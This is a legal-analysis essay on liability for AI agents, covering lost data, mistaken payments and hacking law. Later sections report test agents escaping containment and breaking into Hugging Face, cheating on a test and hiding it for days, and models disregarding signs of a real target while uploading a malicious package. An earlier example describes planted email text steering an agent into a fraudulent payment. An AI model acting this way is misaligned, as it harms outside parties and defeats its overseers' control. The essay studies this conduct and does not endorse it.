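Yao would make the record of exchanges between user and agent the main evidence in these cases, because it can show where the agent departed from its assigned task. But that record may not be enough. Cheong and colleagues point out that the same harmful act could result from poor testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a deliberate compromise to prevent greater harm, and that no one can tell which without internal logs and the developer's hidden instructions. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes to base liability on the reason for an AI failure, which would require developers to keep track of where each part of their work came from.

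A missing log usually hurts the plaintiff first, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Even under *Barker*, Luis would have to show that the agent's design caused his loss before the provider had to justify that design. He could use the storage company's records to prove that the agent sent the delete command, but he could not tell from them whether it was following Dana, the extortionist or its own mistaken plan. If he bases his claim on the missing trash folder, he may not need to know, because the folder would have saved the pictures in all three cases. This is another reason to base a claim on a simple safeguard.

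Courts treat a log that a company destroyed differently from one it never kept. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to repair the harm from lost electronic records if the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and nothing can replace them. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. If Luis complains on day 31, a system that automatically deletes logs after 30 days could therefore have erased his best evidence without any penalty for the provider. He should send a written request to preserve the records as soon as he discovers the loss.

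The rule does not require a provider to create logs. Herbosch's proposal to make record-keeping part of the duty of care would help with that problem, and Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof when defendants control the relevant evidence. American courts have occasionally done something similar. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit him in the eye. California's supreme court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. Luis could invoke that case if he showed that both the provider and the developer had been careless and that one of them must have caused the deletion. The case would not help him if, without the log, it was unclear whether either company had been careless.

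## Lost money, lost data and mistaken purchases

The $100,000 example assumed that a court would compensate Luis for his whole loss. American courts may refuse, even when the provider was clearly careless, because agents mostly cause people to lose money or files rather than injuring them. Dana has extra claims because she has a contract with the provider, but such contracts usually limit what a customer can recover.

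### The economic loss rule

The economic loss rule generally bars plaintiffs from using product liability or negligence law to recover pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The leading case is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), which the US Supreme Court decided under maritime law. Turbines on four oil supertankers malfunctioned, damaging only themselves, and the companies chartering the ships sued the turbine maker for repair costs and lost income. The Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to keep a product from damaging itself.

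The Court reasoned that a buyer whose product fails has lost the benefit of a bargain, which contract law usually covers. The buyer could have negotiated a warranty, bought insurance or paid less for a product without a guarantee. The Court also worried that tort claims for lost profits could make a manufacturer liable for indefinite sums.

Courts apply a similar rule to people who had no contract with the defendant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers after a gas leak drove residents out of the area. California's supreme court refused to let the businesses sue in negligence for lost income, largely because it saw no sensible way to limit who could sue. Similarly, if an agent took a wedding venue's booking site offline, couples, caterers, florists and hotels could all claim to have lost money.

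The argument about bargaining applies well to an events firm that chose its agent and signed a contract, but not to Luis, who never had a chance to negotiate with the provider. The remaining argument, the worry about unlimited claims, is weak when an agent deletes one folder that two people share.

Plaintiffs can avoid the rule in several ways:

- Damage to other property. A manufacturer is liable in tort if its product damages something other than itself. In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J.M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), the Supreme Court treated a skiff and a fishing net that the first owner had added to a boat as other property. Dana's files are likewise separate from the agent that deleted them.
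- A special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), California let an airport restaurant sue a contractor for lost business caused by slow repairs, although the contractor had been hired by the county. The restaurant was an obvious and identifiable victim. Luis would have more trouble, because the provider did not know he existed.
- A duty that exists apart from any contract. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's supreme court let employees sue over a data breach because their employer had a general duty to protect the data it collected.
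- A state with a narrower rule. Florida's supreme court limited the economic loss rule to product liability cases in 2013, so a plaintiff there may do better with negligence, although the plaintiff must still establish a duty of care.

### Whether deleted data is damaged property

If a cleaner threw out a box of Luis's negatives, the cleaner would clearly have destroyed his property. Courts are less sure whether deleting a folder of digital photographs destroys property, and many of their decisions on this question come from insurance disputes.

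In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance Co.* (2003), a mistake during an update crashed a company's database and destroyed its data. A California appeals court held that the company had not suffered a "direct physical loss", because the stored information had no material existence. The same year, in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury Insurance Co.*, a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. It reasoned that an owner who forgets a lock's combination cannot use the lock, but the lock is undamaged. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), by contrast, a power cut erased programming from a company's computers, and an Arizona federal court held that "physical damage" included the loss of use and functionality.

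These cases are imperfect guides to Luis's claim because the judges were interpreting words such as "physical" and "tangible" in insurance policies. A court applying the economic loss rule could give "property" a broader meaning. New York's highest court did so for a different tort in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2007). Nationwide repossessed a computer system it had leased to one of its insurance agents, and he lost access to his emails and customer records. The court allowed him to sue for conversion, the wrongful taking or control of someone's property. It saw no reason to protect a paper document but not an identical electronic one.

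Conversion is an awkward claim against an agent's provider because it requires an intentional act of control over the property. An honest mistake about who owns the property is no defense, but Dana asked only for a clean-up, and nobody at the provider chose the folder. The reasoning in *Thyroff* is more useful to Luis than a conversion claim, because if his pictures count as property when someone seizes them, they should also count when someone carelessly destroys them.

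The provider would answer that the storage company's disks still work and that a file, unlike a negative, can have any number of perfect copies. That is a good argument about the amount of the loss, since Luis has lost little if a backup survives. It is a less convincing argument that he lost no property when the agent deleted the only copy. But no settled American rule protects him, whereas the European Union has passed legislation covering some destroyed data. A business that loses a live database, as PocketOS temporarily did, faces the same uncertainty with much more money at stake.

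### False statements and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Claims for misrepresentation often avoid the economic loss rule, because people who rely on false information usually lose only money. One such claim was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia case in which the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which was that the airline gave no such refunds after travel.

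The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a chatbot or a fixed page supplied the information, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline also argued that its contract terms protected it, but did not submit those terms as evidence. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. He was awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

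The Canadian tribunal's reasoning is easy to apply to sellers and providers whose software communicates with customers, although a small-claims tribunal in Canada sets no precedent for American courts and Air Canada presented a thin defense. Suppose Dana's agent tells her, "I checked, and nobody else uses this folder," and she approves the deletion because of that statement. She could argue that the provider carelessly gave her false information. Luis couldn't make that argument because he didn't rely on anything the agent wrote. Judge Bloom dismissed the outsiders' misrepresentation claim in *Benavides* for the same reason.

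### Contract and warranty claims

Dana can sue for breach of contract if the provider failed to do what it promised, even if it took reasonable care, but the hard part is identifying a promise. A provider that advertises "always asks before it deletes" has probably given an express warranty, which is a specific promise about what the product does. A slogan such as "your tireless assistant" is too vague for a court to measure the product against.

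The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, adds an implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Courts disagree about whether hosted software counts as goods. Even if it does, a seller can usually remove the implied warranty by selling the product "as is". An express warranty is much harder to disclaim, because a seller cannot sensibly make a specific promise and withdraw it elsewhere.

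Dana also has a claim under consumer-protection law if an advertisement misled her. State attorneys general can bring such cases too, and an arbitration clause Dana accepted does not bind a state suing in its own name.

### What providers' terms take away

Under the consumer terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025, a subscriber might recover little through a contract claim alone. The calculation is based on Dana having paid $20 a month for at least a year.

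| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of quality | None; service provided "as is" | None; service provided "as is" |
| Limit on damages | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Most Dana could recover | $240 | $120 |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, unless she opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco |
| Responsibility for results | User must check output before relying on it | User is responsible for the agent's actions |

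Providers revise these documents often, so Dana should save the version that applied when the loss occurred. If she lost $10,000 worth of her own work, she would recover almost nothing under either limit. An arbitrator, who decides a dispute privately in place of a court, would also have to apply a valid limit. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a bank trade group, reports that participants at a 2025 symposium on shopping and payment agents doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against providers. They cited legal costs and arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group.

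Courts do not enforce every such term. The provider must show that Dana agreed to it, which is easy if she ticked a box next to the terms and harder if the only notice was a faint link at the bottom of a page. A court can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning that the provider imposed it unfairly and it is unreasonably one-sided.

Serious misconduct can also defeat a contractual limit on liability. California does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or willful injury, and its supreme court held in 2025 that this also rules out a cap on damages for willful injury. The state generally refuses to enforce advance releases for gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. New York's highest court took a similar position in *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), where the dispatcher for a fire-alarm company with a contractual limit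 on damages ignored alarm signals from a building. An agent provider would probably keep its limit if it overlooked one unusual bug, but might lose it if it received 50 complaints about deleted shared folders, understood the cause and did nothing.

None of these terms binds Luis, because he did not agree to them. Dana's promise to be responsible for the agent cannot reduce what he may claim from the provider, though it might let the provider seek reimbursement from her. OpenAI's 2025 terms required business users to cover some claims by third parties.

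Luis could have a problem if he uses the same agent himself, as many outsiders will now that personal agents are common. A broadly worded arbitration clause in the terms of his own account may appear to cover any dispute between him and the company. Disney made this argument in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's death after a meal at a restaurant on Disney property. The company cited terms he had accepted for its streaming service, then dropped the argument after public criticism. Luis would argue that the folder has nothing to do with his own account.

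### A mistaken purchase

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, may let Dana cancel a purchase without suing the provider. Every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as any automated program that acts without a person's review, which includes both a simple online checkout and an AI agent.

Suppose Dana asks her agent to reorder 120 place cards for a family wedding. The shop sells boxes of 20 for $30, so she needs six boxes for $180. The agent types 120 into the quantity field, and the shop's software accepts an order for 120 boxes at $3,600. Dana finds out from a shipping notice the next day.

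1. *Is there a contract?* Probably. Section 14 of UETA recognizes contracts formed by two electronic agents, as the Consumer Bankers Association notes, even if no individual reviewed what they did.
2. *Is it Dana's contract?* Section 9 attributes an electronic record to the person whose act produced it, and the official comments extend this to orders from a person's own software. Dana gave the agent the task and her payment details, so the shop can treat the order as hers.
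3. *Does the error qualify?* Section 10 lets an individual undo an error that she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If Dana had typed 120 herself, the rule would clearly cover her. Here her agent typed it. The shop would rely on the wording, which refers to an error by the individual. Dana would reply that if the agent's order counts as her act, its mistake should count as hers too.
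4. *Was there a chance to prevent or correct it?* Dana loses this right if the shop's software offered such a chance, for example with a page reading "120 boxes, $3,600. Confirm or edit." The act does not specify that a human must see the page, so the shop could argue that a page her agent clicked through was enough.
5. *What did she do next?* She must promptly tell the shop about the error, take reasonable steps to return the boxes and not benefit from them. If she opens one and uses the cards at the wedding, she may lose the right altogether.

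The shop cannot remove this right with an "all sales final" clause, because the act does not let the parties change it by agreement. A shop that wants its orders to remain binding therefore has a good reason to add a review step. A simple review page that any software can click through may satisfy section 10 without helping Dana. Sending her a message about any order 20 times larger than her last one would help her catch mistakes and save the shop from shipping goods that she would immediately return.

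If section 10 does not apply, Dana can rely on the ordinary law of mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), California's supreme court let a car dealer cancel the sale of a used Jaguar that a newspaper had mistakenly advertised for $12,000 less than the intended price. The dealer won even though it had not checked the advertisement. Courts consider how serious the mistake was, who bore the risk, and whether enforcing the deal would be unconscionable or the other side had reason to know about the error. An order for 2,400 place cards from a customer who usually buys 120 might have alerted the shop. But the shop could argue that Dana accepted the risk by letting software order without her approval.

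If the shop takes the boxes back but Dana pays $90 for return shipping, she could try to recover that amount from the provider. The damages limit would not affect such a small claim. She would still need to identify a promise the provider broke, such as a $300 spending limit that failed.

### Payments from a bank account

A mistaken payment can be harder to reverse, especially if a criminal receives it. Suppose text planted in an email makes Dana's agent send $640 from her personal bank account to "Northgate Rentals", a company that does not exist. Her best hope of recovering the money is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it.

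These rules limit a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers. When a card is lost or stolen, the limit is generally $50 if the consumer reports the loss or theft within two business days of learning of it, and $500 otherwise. A consumer who waits more than 60 days after receiving a statement can face unlimited liability for later transfers. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a bank card, does not increase her liability.

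The outcome therefore depends on whether the transfer was unauthorized. The regulation, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, defines an unauthorized transfer as one made by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device" (a card, code or other means of making transfers), unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission.

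Under the commentary, this exclusion makes a consumer fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. If Dana gives her banking password to her agent's provider, a bank will argue that she is fully liable too. Objecting that software is not a "person" would do little to help her, because a court would then probably treat the agent as her tool and the transfer as her own. If the court instead treated the provider as the person making the transfer, the bank could still rely on the exclusion because she gave the provider her password.

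The Northgate payment is Dana's strongest case. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if a criminal obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. Dana would argue that a criminal she never authorized initiated the transfer by manipulating her agent. The bank would argue that the agent had her password and made the payment, and that the criminal never had the password. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the effect of a compromised agent an open question.

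| How the money left Dana's account | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief stole her password | Unauthorized, so the limits apply |
| Her agent had the password and misread her instruction | Authorized, so she bears the loss |
| Her agent paid after she had told the bank to stop accepting it | Unauthorized, so the limits apply |
| Planted text made her agent pay a criminal | Unsettled |

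Limiting the agent's permissions could improve her legal position as well as her security. If she connects the agent through a service that can only read her balance, she has not given it a way to make transfers, so a bank would have trouble arguing that she had furnished an access device.

### JPMorgan's term and the banks' restrictions

Several banks hold customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), updated on 18 March, the bank treats an agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally" when a customer has given the agent her credentials. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets her, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. She must monitor the agent, and the bank does not promise to screen the agent's transactions. Citi updated its user agreement to make customers responsible for agents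 acting on their behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Wells Fargo has also told customers that they are responsible for what agents do with their money, as PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported in November.

When an agent misreads Dana's instruction, JPMorgan's term largely repeats the result that Regulation E already produces. The term cannot take away protection that the regulation gives her, because United States Code's *Waiver of rights* (2024) bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The agreement also has customers "assume the entire risk" of fraudulent or unauthorized use of their credentials, but the bank could not enforce that sentence against a consumer whose password a thief had stolen. The agreement requires Dana to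 keep a record of when she withdrew the agent's permission, which is sensible, but the bank could not make her prove that a transfer was unauthorized.

The banks have also begun to block agents. JPMorgan blocks outside agents that it detects logging in with a customer's credentials, a spokesperson told Hong (2026) in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*. The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorize through approved services. In *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Albu (2026) reports similar limits at those two banks. Blocking agents protects customers from bad payments, but the banks also have a commercial interest in it. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more.

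For credit cards, federal law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" does not count as unauthorized. Chase's card agreement makes the cardholder responsible for anyone she permits to use the account. The major card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders will not pay for unauthorized transactions, and they have procedures for reversing disputed charges. These protections could help Dana, but a network may treat a purchase by her own agent as authorized.

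The consumer rules do not cover the events firm's business account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally lets a bank hold a business customer to an electronic payment order if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A firm that gives its agent the codes for that procedure could therefore bear a large loss.

A provider may take on some of a bank's duties if it issues its own means of payment. Regulation E can apply to a company that gives consumers a card or other access device for an account at a bank it has no agreement with. Whether an agent's wallet qualifies as such a device depends on how the provider built it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test existing consumer-protection law and lead to litigation.

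Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorize. The payment alert described earlier would have given Dana a chance to stop the Northgate transfer. If she had approved it anyway, the bank would have had a record of her consent, and her claim that the transfer was unauthorized would have been much weaker.

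## Agents that enter websites and computer systems without permission

Some online shops, like some banks, turn agents away. An agent that enters anyway may break a law against hacking as well as the shop's terms. The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. California's counterpart is the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

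In 2026 plaintiffs tried to apply these laws to two different kinds of conduct. In one case, customers sent an agent to shop at a store that did not want it there. In the other, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without any customer asking them to.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

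The shoppers had agreed to this, but Amazon had not. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinct "user-agent string", the label a browser uses to identify itself to a website. A distinct label would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

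Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under both hacking laws. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data those agents had obtained. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' permission was not enough to let a company keep entering Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

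The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that under the CFAA Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon had convinced the trial judge of the loss, but it failed on the first requirement because the appeals judges concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

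The judges reached that conclusion in two steps, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). First, only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon's servers. Second, Perplexity did not gain entry through the Assistant, because it was the user who entered the site, with the Assistant's help. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law also covers a person who causes unauthorized access. The judges were wary of stretching a criminal statute, since under Amazon's theory its own customers might have been committing a crime.

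The court decided only who was entering the site. It did not hold that a shopper's consent overrides a store's refusal, and it added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. If Dana sends an agent to a shop that bans agents, the shop could close her account or sue her for breach of contract. Her complaint against the agent's provider would then be that it never warned her the shop might do this.

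### Browsing from a provider's own computer

The Ninth Circuit judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's movable property, as one possible claim. That claim would be difficult in California, where the state's supreme court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that a computer's owner must show damage to the computer or impairment of its functioning. An agent that merely buys something from a website causes neither.

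The ruling also depends on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. Muse and Dots run on cloud computers, so they do not fit that advice. When Muse opens a shop's website for Dana, the request comes from a machine that Meta supplies, so the shop could argue that Meta itself accessed the site. Meta would answer that the machine was following Dana's instructions. Isolating an agent on a separate computer protects the user's files but may weaken the provider's defense under hacking law.

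In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users. He warns that a provider could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the responsible party.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation is unproven, but if the facts about the servers differ from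 what Perplexity told the judges, the August ruling may help Perplexity less.

Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a notice saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. It had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

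An agent would prevent most of these disputes by identifying itself to each site, and by stopping and telling the user when a site refuses it. Both safeguards are cheap to build, but they would let a dominant store shut out rival shopping tools by refusing every agent. According to Goldman, people would face legal risk in everyday browsing if they had to check each site's terms first, but site owners need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, and Amazon had stated its wishes clearly.

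### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and tried for days to hide it, and that the break-in was an offshoot of that larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

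The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that three protections were missing or inadequate:

- OpenAI had left out or removed safeguards that it builds into the models it releases.
- The test environment was supposed to contain the agents but had flaws they could exploit.
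- OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already left the environment and were using other people's resources.

OpenAI has said that it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, days later.

OpenAI had a reason for the first omission. Testers learn little about how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try, so they often need to remove the refusals. But removing them makes an escape more dangerous, so a careful company would spend more on isolation and monitoring during such a test. Under Learned Hand's formula, more precautions are justified because the probability and size of the possible loss both rise.

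The monitoring failure is probably the easiest to connect to the harm. The attack lasted two and a half days, so an alarm that stopped the agents after one hour would have prevented most of it, regardless of why they started. An alarm in the weeks before the attack might have prevented all of it.

Observers disagree about how to describe the incident. Ballard Spahr quotes the view that it was "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to disable the safeguards. That description suits a negligence claim, which requires a careless decision by a person or company.

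### Anthropic's test incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during its misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* attributed the incidents only partly to the configuration error. The company also judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which differs from Painter's account of OpenAI's agents.

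A company that assesses its own model has an interest in the result, so its criticism is more convincing than its reassurance. A plaintiff could also use that criticism against the company, since courts generally let plaintiffs present a defendant's own statements as evidence. The plaintiff could argue that staff failed to check that the test was isolated, and that nothing stopped the model when it kept going after seeing signs of a real target. The first failure is an ordinary mistake that a checklist might catch. The second is more relevant to products, because a customer's agent can also misjudge which system it is in, like the agent that confused a live database with a test one.

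### From tests to products

Nobody had bought the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Product liability law covers companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, so a design defect claim is a poor fit for an experimental model that its developer never released. Warnings would not help either, because the victims are outsiders. The missing safeguards matter mainly in negligence claims.

A developer testing an agent also has no user to share the blame, because the developer chooses the model, the task, the permissions and the safeguards. In Luis's case, by contrast, the provider can point to Dana's vague instruction and the permissions she granted. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code also prevents the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy.

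For product providers, the incidents matter most as notice of the risk. A provider that gives its agent a hard task and broad network access can no longer plausibly claim that an intrusion into someone else's system was unforeseeable. But the incidents may not be similar enough to a customer's accident to help prove a defect. A provider would object that OpenAI had removed protections its customers' agents still have, and California's own description of the safeguards in released models supports that objection. If a plaintiff's personal agent guessed a neighbor's password, ten similar complaints from other customers would be better evidence of a defect than the break-in at Hugging Face.

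The incidents may also provide evidence about safeguards. A company that can cut off a runaway test within minutes will struggle to argue that a similar control for its customers' agents is impractical. The comparison is imperfect because a personal agent needs the internet for its work, while a test can often run without it, but an alarm for unusual activity is useful for both.

### Intent under hacking law

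At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on what happened at OpenAI would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. When an employee intends to break in, courts can often attribute that intent to the employer. Under the provisions that Ballard Spahr lists, prosecutors would have to prove intentional access, an intent to defraud, or the knowing transmission of code that intentionally causes damage. Justice Department policy also requires them to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time, why the access was unauthorized.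 Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for such incidents.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case helps both sides here. If an agent is a tool, its user is the one who gains access. OpenAI was the user in its own test, so it would have more trouble than Perplexity denying that it accessed anything. But a tool has no intent that a court could attribute to OpenAI, so the prosecutor would still have to show that a human being had the intent.

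Ohm's substitution works less well for Anthropic's incidents. An employee whose manager said an exercise was simulated could honestly believe the targets were fake, and so not know the facts that made the access unauthorized. That defense would weaken as evidence mounted that the targets were real.

Lawyers have proposed two ways to establish the missing knowledge. One is to infer it from earlier incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth, he would treat the next incident as at least knowing.

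Repeated incidents prove awareness of a risk, but criminal law usually requires more than that. A builder who puts up 500 towers can be almost certain that somebody will die on one of them, yet nobody would say that the builder knowingly killed a particular worker. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If there were 200 tests, anyone starting another would know that a loss of control was quite likely, but if there were 800,000, the chance would be about one in 10,000. Even someone who knows that a loss of control is likely does not necessarily know that agents will enter a stranger's computer. The alleged losses of control would be much stronger evidence of negligence, for which a known risk is enough.

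The other proposal is willful blindness, under which a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird (2026) cites *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. The US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The fryer's maker had copied a competitor's product and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. An AI company might meet this test if managers turned off an alarm because they expected it to report intrusions. Buying a poor alarm, or failing to read its reports, would usually be careless at most. According to Alston & Bird, as of 30 July no court had dealt with criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents.

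A civil lawsuit under the CFAA has a lower standard of proof than a prosecution, but the plaintiff still has to show the same intent. The section that allows private lawsuits also excludes any action for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A victim who complains that a company left out a safeguard must therefore rely mainly on state law.

### Negligence without intent

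A negligence claim avoids the problem because the plaintiff only has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a poorly isolated environment and failed to watch them. It would not matter that OpenAI's staff were horrified by the result. Ohm told the subcommittee that state negligence and product liability claims, along with laws against unfair or deceptive practices, may already give victims a remedy. He recommended clearer legislation because he expects the case law to be confusing.

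A company that has been hacked mostly pays for investigators, repairs and staff time. The CFAA expressly counts the cost of responding to an offense and restoring data as a loss, but a claim under it requires intent. Negligence doesn't require intent, but the economic loss rule may bar recovery of the same costs unless the company can show damage to its property, and courts disagree about whether data is property. Hugging Face may therefore be unable to recover its losses without proving intent.

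Ohm also urged senators to consider strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Reasonable care would then be no defense in these most serious cases. The rule might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and it would not cover Luis's folder.

### Four attempts to restrain AI companies

Four sets of plaintiffs have asked courts to change how AI companies behave, rather than to compensate a victim. Their legal theories differ more than a reader of the headlines would expect.

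| Plaintiff | Main wrong alleged | Relief sought | Main hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Causing access to computers without permission | Injunction | Its own financial loss, and OpenAI's knowledge |
| Four nonprofits | Developing AI systems that the companies cannot control | Injunction against five companies | A loss to each nonprofit, caused by each company |
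| California | Unsafe testing and misleading assurances | Abatement, injunction and civil penalties | Harm to the public as a whole |
| Florida | Endangering and misleading consumers, in its June complaint | Temporary halt to further development | Breadth of the order |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws. This helps LASST because the CDAFA gives the owner or lessee of the computer or data the right to sue, and LASST owns none of the computers or data that the agents accessed.

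In effect, LASST alleges that OpenAI has a duty not to cause intrusions or make strangers bear the consequences of unsafe experiments. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST claims OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". As evidence, LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable cybersecurity guardrails and to give the agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. It seeks a court order against knowingly accessing computers without authorization and against unfair practices, but does not seek damages.

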